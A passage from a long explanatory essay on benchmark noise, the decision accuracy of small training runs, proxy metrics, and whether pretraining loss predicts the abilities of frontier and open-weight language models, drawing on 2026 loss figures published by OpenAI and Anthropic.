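The best and worst of the 25 corpora are 7.6 points apart, so neighbours in the ranking differ by about 0.3 points on average. If the corpora were evenly spaced, the average gap over all pairs would be 2.7 points.

### Sampling error

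A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The table gives this error at 60% accuracy and the error of the difference between two such models. The last column assumes that both models answer the same questions and that exactly one model is right on 20% of them. All errors are in percentage points.

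| Benchmark | Questions | One model | Difference, separate questions | Difference, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Testing both models on the same questions makes the difference between their scores more reliable, because an easy sample raises both scores and hardly changes the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compares this to school exams, where a 10-point lead means more if both pupils sat the same paper. For two models with similar scores, the standard error of the difference is about √(q/n), where q is the share of questions that only one of them gets right and n is the number of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish these paired differences and their standard errors, because a reader can't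 work out the errors from two overall scores.

A common threshold for taking a difference seriously is two standard errors. With paired questions, that is about 0.9 points on HellaSwag, 1.8 on ARC-Easy and 2.5 on WinoGrande. A gap of 2.7 points would therefore be only just detectable on WinoGrande, and a gap of 0.3 points between neighbouring recipes would not be detectable on any of the three. Averaging ten benchmarks, each with an independent error of about a point, reduces the error to about 0.3 points, which is still as large as the gap between neighbours.

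Sampling error affects decision accuracy less than one might expect, because the small and large models answer the same questions. Models trained on a corpus that happens to suit those questions may score well at both sizes. Published decision accuracies may therefore be somewhat higher than they would be if the large models were tested on new questions.

### Noise from training

Scores also vary because training is partly random. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some corpora, the standard deviation between billion-parameter runs differing only in their seed could reach 2 points on most benchmarks. Scores vary within a run too. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that ARC-Challenge accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 points in the last 30 checkpoints of billion-parameter models. Every checkpoint is tested on the same questions, so this variation is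 in addition to the sampling error.

Heineman and colleagues combine this noise with the differences between recipes in one measure:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, over models trained with similar compute

noise = standard deviation / average score, over the last few checkpoints of a run

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

If recipes score between 40% and 46%, and checkpoints of one run have a standard deviation of 0.5 points around a similar average, the ratio of spread to noise is about 12. Checkpoint noise can be measured without extra training runs, and it was a good substitute for noise between runs. Across benchmarks, it accounted for 82% of the variation in noise from different starting parameters and 86% of that from different data orders.

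On the DataDecide models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy across benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well. The correlation is probably slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the measure of spread that correlated best out of about 20, although many others gave similar results. The chosen measure also depends only on the two extreme models, so a single very poor corpus could make a benchmark seem better at separating the other models than it is.

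Some remedies take little compute. Averaging the last few checkpoints of both the small and the large models raised decision accuracy on a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios, instead of the full exam, raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Mislabelled questions may be one source of noise, since half of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

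### Answer probabilities instead of accuracy

Replacing accuracy with the answer loss in bits per byte gave a larger improvement. In this table from Heineman and colleagues, the ratios come from billion-parameter models, and decision accuracy measures how well results from 150-million-parameter models predict the larger models' ranking.

| Benchmark | Ratio, accuracy | Ratio, answer loss | Decision accuracy, accuracy | Decision accuracy, answer loss |
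|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| SIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

The ratio only roughly predicts how much decision accuracy improves. On ARC-Easy the ratio tripled but decision accuracy did not improve, while on HellaSwag the ratio rose by a quarter and decision accuracy rose by 21 points. Part of the mismatch may come from measuring the ratio on much larger models than those used to make the decisions.

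The last column may also make the answer loss look more useful than it is. Heineman and colleagues' formula for decision accuracy uses the same score for the small and large models. By that definition, 95.3% on HellaSwag is how often the small models' answer loss predicted which large model would have the lower answer loss, but a developer may care which one answers more questions correctly.

Magnusson and colleagues tested that by keeping the large models' accuracy as the target and changing only how they scored the small models. They used the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for its length. This is similar to the answer loss, but it averages probabilities instead of their logarithms. With 0.01% of the target's compute, roughly what a 10-million-parameter model needs, this kind of score gave decision accuracies above 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests.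 The small models were too weak for their accuracy on the programming tests to be informative. On two mathematics tests, decision accuracy stayed close to chance unless the researchers also changed the target from accuracy to answer probability.

At small sizes, adding up the probabilities of all the listed answers, right and wrong, worked about as well as using the probability of the right answer alone. Scores that penalised probability on wrong answers were worse or no better. A very small model probably can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the probability it gives to both indicates whether its training corpus contained similar text. Once the small runs used more than about a tenth of the target model's compute, accuracy and the scores that compare right with wrong answers tended to be better for choosing between recipes.

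### The same settings for every recipe

Better scores do not help if the small runs are biased towards certain recipes. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) ranked 23 data recipes by validation loss, first with models of 125 million parameters and then with target models of a billion. The researchers tuned the target models' training settings separately for each recipe, as a developer would before an expensive run, but used the same settings for all the small models. The ranking from the small models was very different from the target ranking when they were trained at a standard learning rate, but became reliable at a much lower one.

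DataDecide does not test for this problem. It uses a learning rate that depends on model size but is the same for all 25 corpora, even at the largest size. Its decision accuracies therefore apply to developers who will not tune the final run for the corpus they choose.

### Eight models with clear losses and unclear scores

Even when recipes share a corpus, small models often can't show whether a recipe that lowers loss also raises scores. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150-million-parameter models repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens. They tried to delay memorisation by replacing some input tokens with random ones, training on reversed text half the time, and sometimes having the model predict a token further ahead. Here are the eight models they tested, from lowest to highest loss,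 with zero-shot accuracy in percent.

| Changes to training | Loss | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Challenge | WinoGrande | COPA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% random, reversed, further ahead | 3.792 | 26.1 | 53.2 | 27.6 | 49.6 | 58.0 | 42.9 |
| Reversed, further ahead | 3.824 | 25.9 | 52.3 | 27.5 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 42.1 |
| 15% random | 3.826 | 25.5 | 57.6 | 25.4 | 50.1 | 54.0 | 42.5 |
| Further ahead | 3.870 | 25.4 | 53.8 | 25.4 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 43.3 |
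| 15% random, reversed | 3.884 | 26.2 | 53.2 | 25.3 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 41.2 |
| 15% random, further ahead | 3.909 | 26.0 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 50.7 | 52.0 | 41.2 |
| Reversed | 3.910 | 25.6 | 54.0 | 24.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 42.5 |
| None | 4.000 | 25.1 | 56.0 | 24.9 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 41.0 |

The model with the lowest loss has the second-highest mean accuracy. Excluding ties, the model with lower loss has the higher mean accuracy in 19 of 26 pairs. But seven of those 19 pairs include the unmodified model, which is last on both measures. Among the other seven models, the model with lower loss has the higher mean accuracy in 12 of 19 pairs.

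Chen and colleagues sensibly treat loss as their main measure and the benchmarks as supporting evidence, but the benchmark evidence is weak. The WinoGrande scores are all consistent with guessing, and the HellaSwag scores are barely above the chance level of 25%. COPA, a test of cause and effect, has only 100 questions in its usual validation split, so each score has a standard error of about 5 points. Without COPA, the model with 15% random tokens has the highest mean benchmark score, the lowest-loss model drops to third, and one of the modified models falls below the unmodified one.

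The PIQA scores may reflect a real effect that goes in the opposite direction from loss. The two models trained only to predict the next token in ordinary order score 56.0% and 57.6%, while the six also trained on reversed text or on predicting tokens further ahead score between 52.3% and 54.0%. This pattern was not predicted in advance, so it needs a separate test.

The choice of benchmarks also favours agreement between scores and validation loss. Chen and colleagues dropped several tests that gave no useful signal, including ARC-Easy, on which the eight models scored almost the same. They kept five partly because their scores ranked the models in a plausible order given validation loss, so those five are not independent evidence that loss predicts scores.

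### Smooth curves that can still mislead

Validation loss can be very repeatable. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* ran the same recipes on three separately drawn sets of a billion tokens. The standard deviation of the loss between sets was 0.0002 to 0.003, while the best batch size had a loss about 0.02 lower than the next smaller one. This kind of noise was therefore unlikely to affect a choice of batch size based on loss.

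As batch size changed, the answer loss on eight benchmarks gave smoother curves than accuracy did, and the clear curves agreed with validation loss. The paper reports an exception, DiLoCo, a method in which several copies of a model train separately and periodically combine their changes. The table compares DiLoCo with ordinary training of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model for the same number of parameter updates.

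| Updates | Method | Validation loss | HellaSwag accuracy | HellaSwag bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,815 | Ordinary, batch of 512 | 3.137 | 40.5% | 0.909 |
| 3,815 | Ordinary, batch of 1,024 | 3.128 | 39.9% | 0.908 |
| 3,815 | DiLoCo | 3.139 | 42.7% | 0.907 |
| 5,722 | Ordinary, batch of 512 | 3.091 | 40.7% | 0.898 |
| 5,722 | Ordinary, batch of 1,024 | 3.122 | 43.2% | 0.904 |
| 5,722 | DiLoCo | 3.128 | 45.8% | 0.903 |

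DiLoCo has the highest accuracy but also the highest validation loss in both comparisons. In the shorter one, it also has the lowest answer loss, by a small margin. In the longer one, both answer loss and validation loss are lower for the batch of 512 than for DiLoCo, although its accuracy is 5 points lower. A smoother score is easier to read, but it can consistently favor a less accurate recipe.

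The gaps are several times HellaSwag's sampling error, though training noise could explain part of them. The DiLoCo figures are the best of four configurations, chosen separately for each column, so the accuracy and the loss may come from different models. With the batch of 512, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points between the two budgets even though loss fell by 0.046, which suggests that a single accuracy figure here can be off by a point or more.

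### Losses on many kinds of text

Since different corpora can have different relations between loss and scores, one alternative is to measure loss on many kinds of text and find out which kinds matter. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, did this with 90 public models and text from 9,841 web domains, without training any models for the analysis. For each domain j, they computed

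γⱼ = Σ sign(yₖ − yₗ) · (rankⱼ(k) − rankⱼ(l))

over all pairs of models k and l. Here y is a model's error on a benchmark and rankⱼ is the position of its loss on that domain, counted from the lowest. Suppose three models have errors of 50%, 40% and 30%. If their losses on a domain rank 3, 2 and 1, the three pairs contribute 1, 2 and 1, for a total of 4. If the losses rank 1, 3 and 2, the total is −2. Using ranks keeps a single model with an unusually high loss from dominating the result.

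To build a training corpus, the researchers took all the text from the domain with the highest value, then the next, until they had enough. They also trained a simple classifier to pick out similar pages. When they tested 160-million-parameter models on eight benchmarks, this corpus had an average rank of 1.75 among the methods compared (lower is better), against 3.75 for unselected text. A hand-designed filter did slightly better, at 1.375, once they matched its language setting to each benchmark.

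Thrush and colleagues then announced a second set of experiments in advance, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and scores averaged across 22 benchmarks. Their method improved on the existing filter when both started from raw web text, and the advantage grew with model size. It gave no benefit on text that others had already filtered heavily. Domain values ranged from 0.23 to 0.33 in the filtered text and from −0.07 to 0.32 in the raw text. These values are averages over pairs and can't exceed a third when ranks are scaled from 0 to 1, so nearly every filtered domain was probably close to the maximum, with little difference between domains for the method to use.

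The wide range of model sizes raises the correlations for most domains, so the choice between domains depends on the remaining differences. The method could also predict models' benchmark rankings from their losses alone, including for models with unusual architectures such as Mamba. It was less accurate for models trained on unusual data, such as Microsoft's Phi models.

### Following a written solution

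Another option is to measure how well a model predicts a good solution to the benchmark's own problems. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, run a model over solutions written by a human expert or a stronger model. At each token they record a statistic, such as whether the solution's token is among the model's five most likely predictions, and then take a weighted average across tokens. They combine ten statistics with eight weightings to get 80 proxy metrics.

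They tested these on the DataDecide models, using solutions written by Llama 3.3 70B. The best metric was the top-five measure with extra weight on common tokens. It got more than 85% of pairs right with 4-million-parameter models and about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Ranking by benchmark accuracy needed about 10,000 times as much compute to match that. Models this small can't solve the problems, but they can learn common words and phrases, and they evidently learn more of those used in explanations from some corpora than from others.

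The 85% is probably optimistic for a new set of corpora, because Patel and colleagues picked the best of 80 metrics using the same 25 corpora on which they report its result. A stricter test used 18 reasoning models from six families and six difficult benchmarks, and chose or fitted the metrics without using scores from the benchmarks being predicted. Loss on web text had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with accuracy. The best single metric reached 0.54, and a weighted combination of all 80 reached 0.81. Many of the 18 models were also used to fit the combination, so it may do less well on other models.

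No single metric was best for every purpose. When the researchers used early checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast its final scores, the proxy metrics had an average error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for loss on web text. On HellaSwag, the errors were 0.3 and 9.4 points, respectively, but on ARC-Easy, web-text loss was more accurate, with an error of 0.1 points compared with 4.9 for the chosen proxy metric.

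## Pretraining loss and capability in the strongest models

Patel and colleagues found that loss on web text only weakly predicted the accuracy of 18 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train such models extensively with reinforcement learning after pretraining, a stage that most of the experiments so far left out. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their models, which lets researchers compare loss with ability in the strongest systems.

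### OpenAI's figures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If he is right, measuring how well a model predicts text also measures progress in ability. He offered the figures as a basis for shared limits on development that companies would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

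The data cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's forecast of "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though Pachocki says he doesn't know what they will be.

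These losses are far below the 1.73 estimated for the largest GPT-3 model, partly because code is more predictable than prose. A model with loss L typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−L), which is 37% at a loss of 0.99, 47% at 0.76 and 50% at 0.69. So that probability rose by only about ten percentage points from GPT-3.5 to models that solve open mathematical problems.

Pachocki matches losses with abilities after the fact, so the link between them is much looser than in the work of Gadre and colleagues or Bhagia and colleagues, who fitted curves to small models and then tested the curves on larger ones. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The models that solved the open problems had also gone through reinforcement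 learning, so a base model with a loss of 0.76 might not solve them, and a better-trained model with a higher loss might.

Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. Since every model is tested on the same text, a small sample distorts comparisons between models less than it distorts the absolute figures. It may matter more that the text is narrow, because a model trained on more code could do better on this test without being better at anything else.

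### The acceleration in 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR fitted a line with one bend to the losses, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model, and put the bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

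The usual scaling law predicts that if training compute grows by the same factor every year, loss will fall by less each year, because the part that training can still remove shrinks by the same proportion every year. The decline can accelerate only if compute grows faster, developers use it better, or the training text becomes more like the test text.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the acceleration as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The size is uncertain partly because the earlier losses don't lie on a straight line. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss, and that steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. The rate of 0.022 a year therefore averages an early drop and a long plateau.

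The plateau may be partly an artefact of OpenAI changing its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. Longer tokens raise the loss per token, so without a correction the change could have hidden some real improvement in 2024, though it would not explain the drop two years later.

A less dramatic explanation for the drop in loss is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and criticises METR for not treating catching up as the default explanation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the drop in loss came from catching up, the rate since February is a poor basis for forecasting 2027.

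Anthropic's losses give this idea some support. On 4 December the company published a curve that runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own test data and, as Davidmanheim notes, Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then while OpenAI's was fairly flat. We would expect a smaller bend in the curve if Anthropic had less of a backlog, but a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster at all.

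### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the curve as part of a reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can, for example, forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He mainly objects that loss misses much of what makes a finished model capable. The table takes his examples from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with scores on Anthropic's own capability index. The OpenAI losses are approximate.

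| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are not reasoning models. GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher on the index, or about 3.6 points for every 0.01 nats. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with a loss only 0.002 nats lower. At the same rate, that difference in loss would account for less than one point, so almost all of the gain must have come from something the loss does not measure. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but ranks third among them on the index.

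The Claude models differ less but follow the same pattern, with a 10-point rise at nearly constant loss. Kaplan picked these examples to make a point, so they are evidence that large gaps occur at equal loss, but not of how common those gaps are.

Kaplan also objects to using loss as a limit because developers could manipulate the measured loss to make a model seem weaker than it is. A limit on pretraining alone would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

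### Why reinforcement learning doesn't appear in the loss

The simplest reason is that OpenAI measures the loss of the base model, before reinforcement learning begins, so later training cannot change it. The nearly identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 suggest that OpenAI built them on the same or closely related base models. If so, their losses would have been nearly equal however much reinforcement learning followed.

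Measuring the loss again after reinforcement learning would not solve the problem. In reinforcement learning, the model writes attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt with a correct answer scores well even if it looks nothing like the text in a validation set. A model can therefore get much better at solving problems without getting better at predicting the validation text.

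When a model reasons in writing, a modest improvement in its accuracy on each step can greatly increase the share of problems it solves. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. If errors are independent, it solves the whole problem 11% of the time. If reinforcement learning then trains it to check its work, and it catches and fixes half of its errors, it gets each step right 90% of the time and solves the problem 35% of the time. If it fixes three quarters of them, it solves the problem 60% of the time. The base model's loss is the same in all three cases.

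In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training (supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness, the software that connects the model to tools, lets the model apply it. He is still struck by how well OpenAI's losses correlate with perceived performance in real use. That correlation is compatible with Kaplan's examples, because OpenAI improved both pretraining and everything after it over several years, so loss and ability would improve together over the whole series.

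Reinforcement learning may not explain all of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that three changes arrived within a few months of each other: heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computation spent on each answer, and models that write out their reasoning. Progress sped up at about that time on three of Epoch AI's four measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted settings. If so, how much ability the base model's loss misses depends on how closely a test resembles the tasks used in reinforcement learning.

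### Loss and ability speed up at different times

OpenAI's base loss and ability began improving faster at different times, whereas they should speed up together if base loss largely determined ability. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread begun that year, discusses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's models drove the change, while their base loss was on its plateau. In 2026 the loss started to fall several times faster, but according to Techkoll, METR found no matching change in the Epoch index or in its own capability index.

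The mismatch between falling loss and rising scores in 2026 is large. If every drop of 0.028 nats added 10 index points, as between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a drop of 0.156 nats a year would add about 56 points a year. Epoch AI puts the actual rise in the best score at 16.6 points a year. The comparison is rough because the predicted rate comes from only two models, and Anthropic's points may not be the same size as Epoch AI's. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that a lower base loss adds less to a model that already reasons well, that gains from other sources slowed, or that some of the drop in loss is specific to code.

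Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less reviewed than its reports. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ both in base loss and in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and the balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models. Both capability indexes let models write as much as they need, so better use of those tokens can raise scores while the loss stays flat. The index could therefore rise steadily even if the cause changed from better reasoning in 2024 and 2025 to better pretraining in 2026.

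Some evidence supports treating these as separate abilities. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that the ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Tests of this ability are also the most similar to the few-shot benchmarks on which loss predicted base models' scores.

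The timing of the acceleration also differs between companies. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's models showed no acceleration in 2024 but did show one in late 2025, also roughly a doubling. He suspects that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later, whereas others credit coding agents that help with AI development. Under either explanation, a relation between loss and ability fitted to one company's models in one year would give wrong predictions for another company's models.

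### Nineteen open-weight models

The companies' own series can't separate the effect of loss from the effect of time, because later base models usually have lower losses. Open-weight models are better suited to this. Developers release them in many sizes, so models from the same month can have very different losses, and anyone can download the parameters and measure those losses on the same text.

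Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a post of 30 November, used 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's loss, corrected for differences in tokenizers, and fitted a formula for the finished model's score on the Epoch index:

index = a − b × loss + c × release date

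The constant c is the yearly gain for models with the same base loss. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Over the 18 months of data, a new model would score about 10 points higher than an old one with the same base loss. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so the gain at fixed loss was 52% of that rate, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

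The formula has an R² of 0.90, so it accounts for 90% of the variation in index scores among the 19 models. This close fit comes from loss and release date together, and the wide range of model sizes makes it easier to get, as with the GPT-3 models. The largest model has about 125 times as many parameters as the smallest. The formula's errors can still be sizeable. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, it typically misses by about 3, which is the difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet.

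The 6.9 points reflect more than reinforcement learning, because release date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months. That includes longer reasoning, better fine-tuning data and training text with more exam-style questions, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found can raise scores on its own. The estimate could also be biased if the measured loss is a noisy guide to base model quality. The regression would then give loss too little weight and attribute some of the improvement in pretraining to release date.

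However, every model in the regression is already a reasoning model, so the estimate leaves out the first jump, from models like GPT-4o to models like o1, which added 15.5 points on Anthropic's index with no change in loss.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the strongest closed models. One reason it might not is that developers of small open models can train them on the outputs of stronger models, which could raise their scores at a given base loss. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use this way. Ivanov also reports that restricting the data to one developer changed the estimate more than minor changes in method did, although 52% stayed within the error bars.

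### Does a loss on code mislead?

The regression can also be used to test one objection to OpenAI's chart. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape is an artefact of measurement, because newer models train more heavily on code and the chart shows loss only on code. His concern is reasonable, since in Lourie, Hu and Cho's comparison, loss on code was a poor predictor of how well models trained on C4 handled English.

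Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, using a mixture of three datasets for each. All the text was newer than the models' training data, so no model could have memorised it. The three losses correlated strongly, and the gain at fixed loss was much the same whichever one Ivanov used.

That weakens Ord's objection but doesn't settle it for OpenAI's models. Among models that range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, size alone will make the losses on code and web text correlate closely, and a shift of a few hundredths of a nat towards code could go unnoticed. The correlations were also sometimes weaker between individual datasets than between the mixtures, and OpenAI's test set comes from a single codebase. OpenAI could check this by measuring the same 13 base models' loss on recent web text. If the bend in February 2026 appeared there too, extra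 code in the training corpus would be unlikely to explain it.
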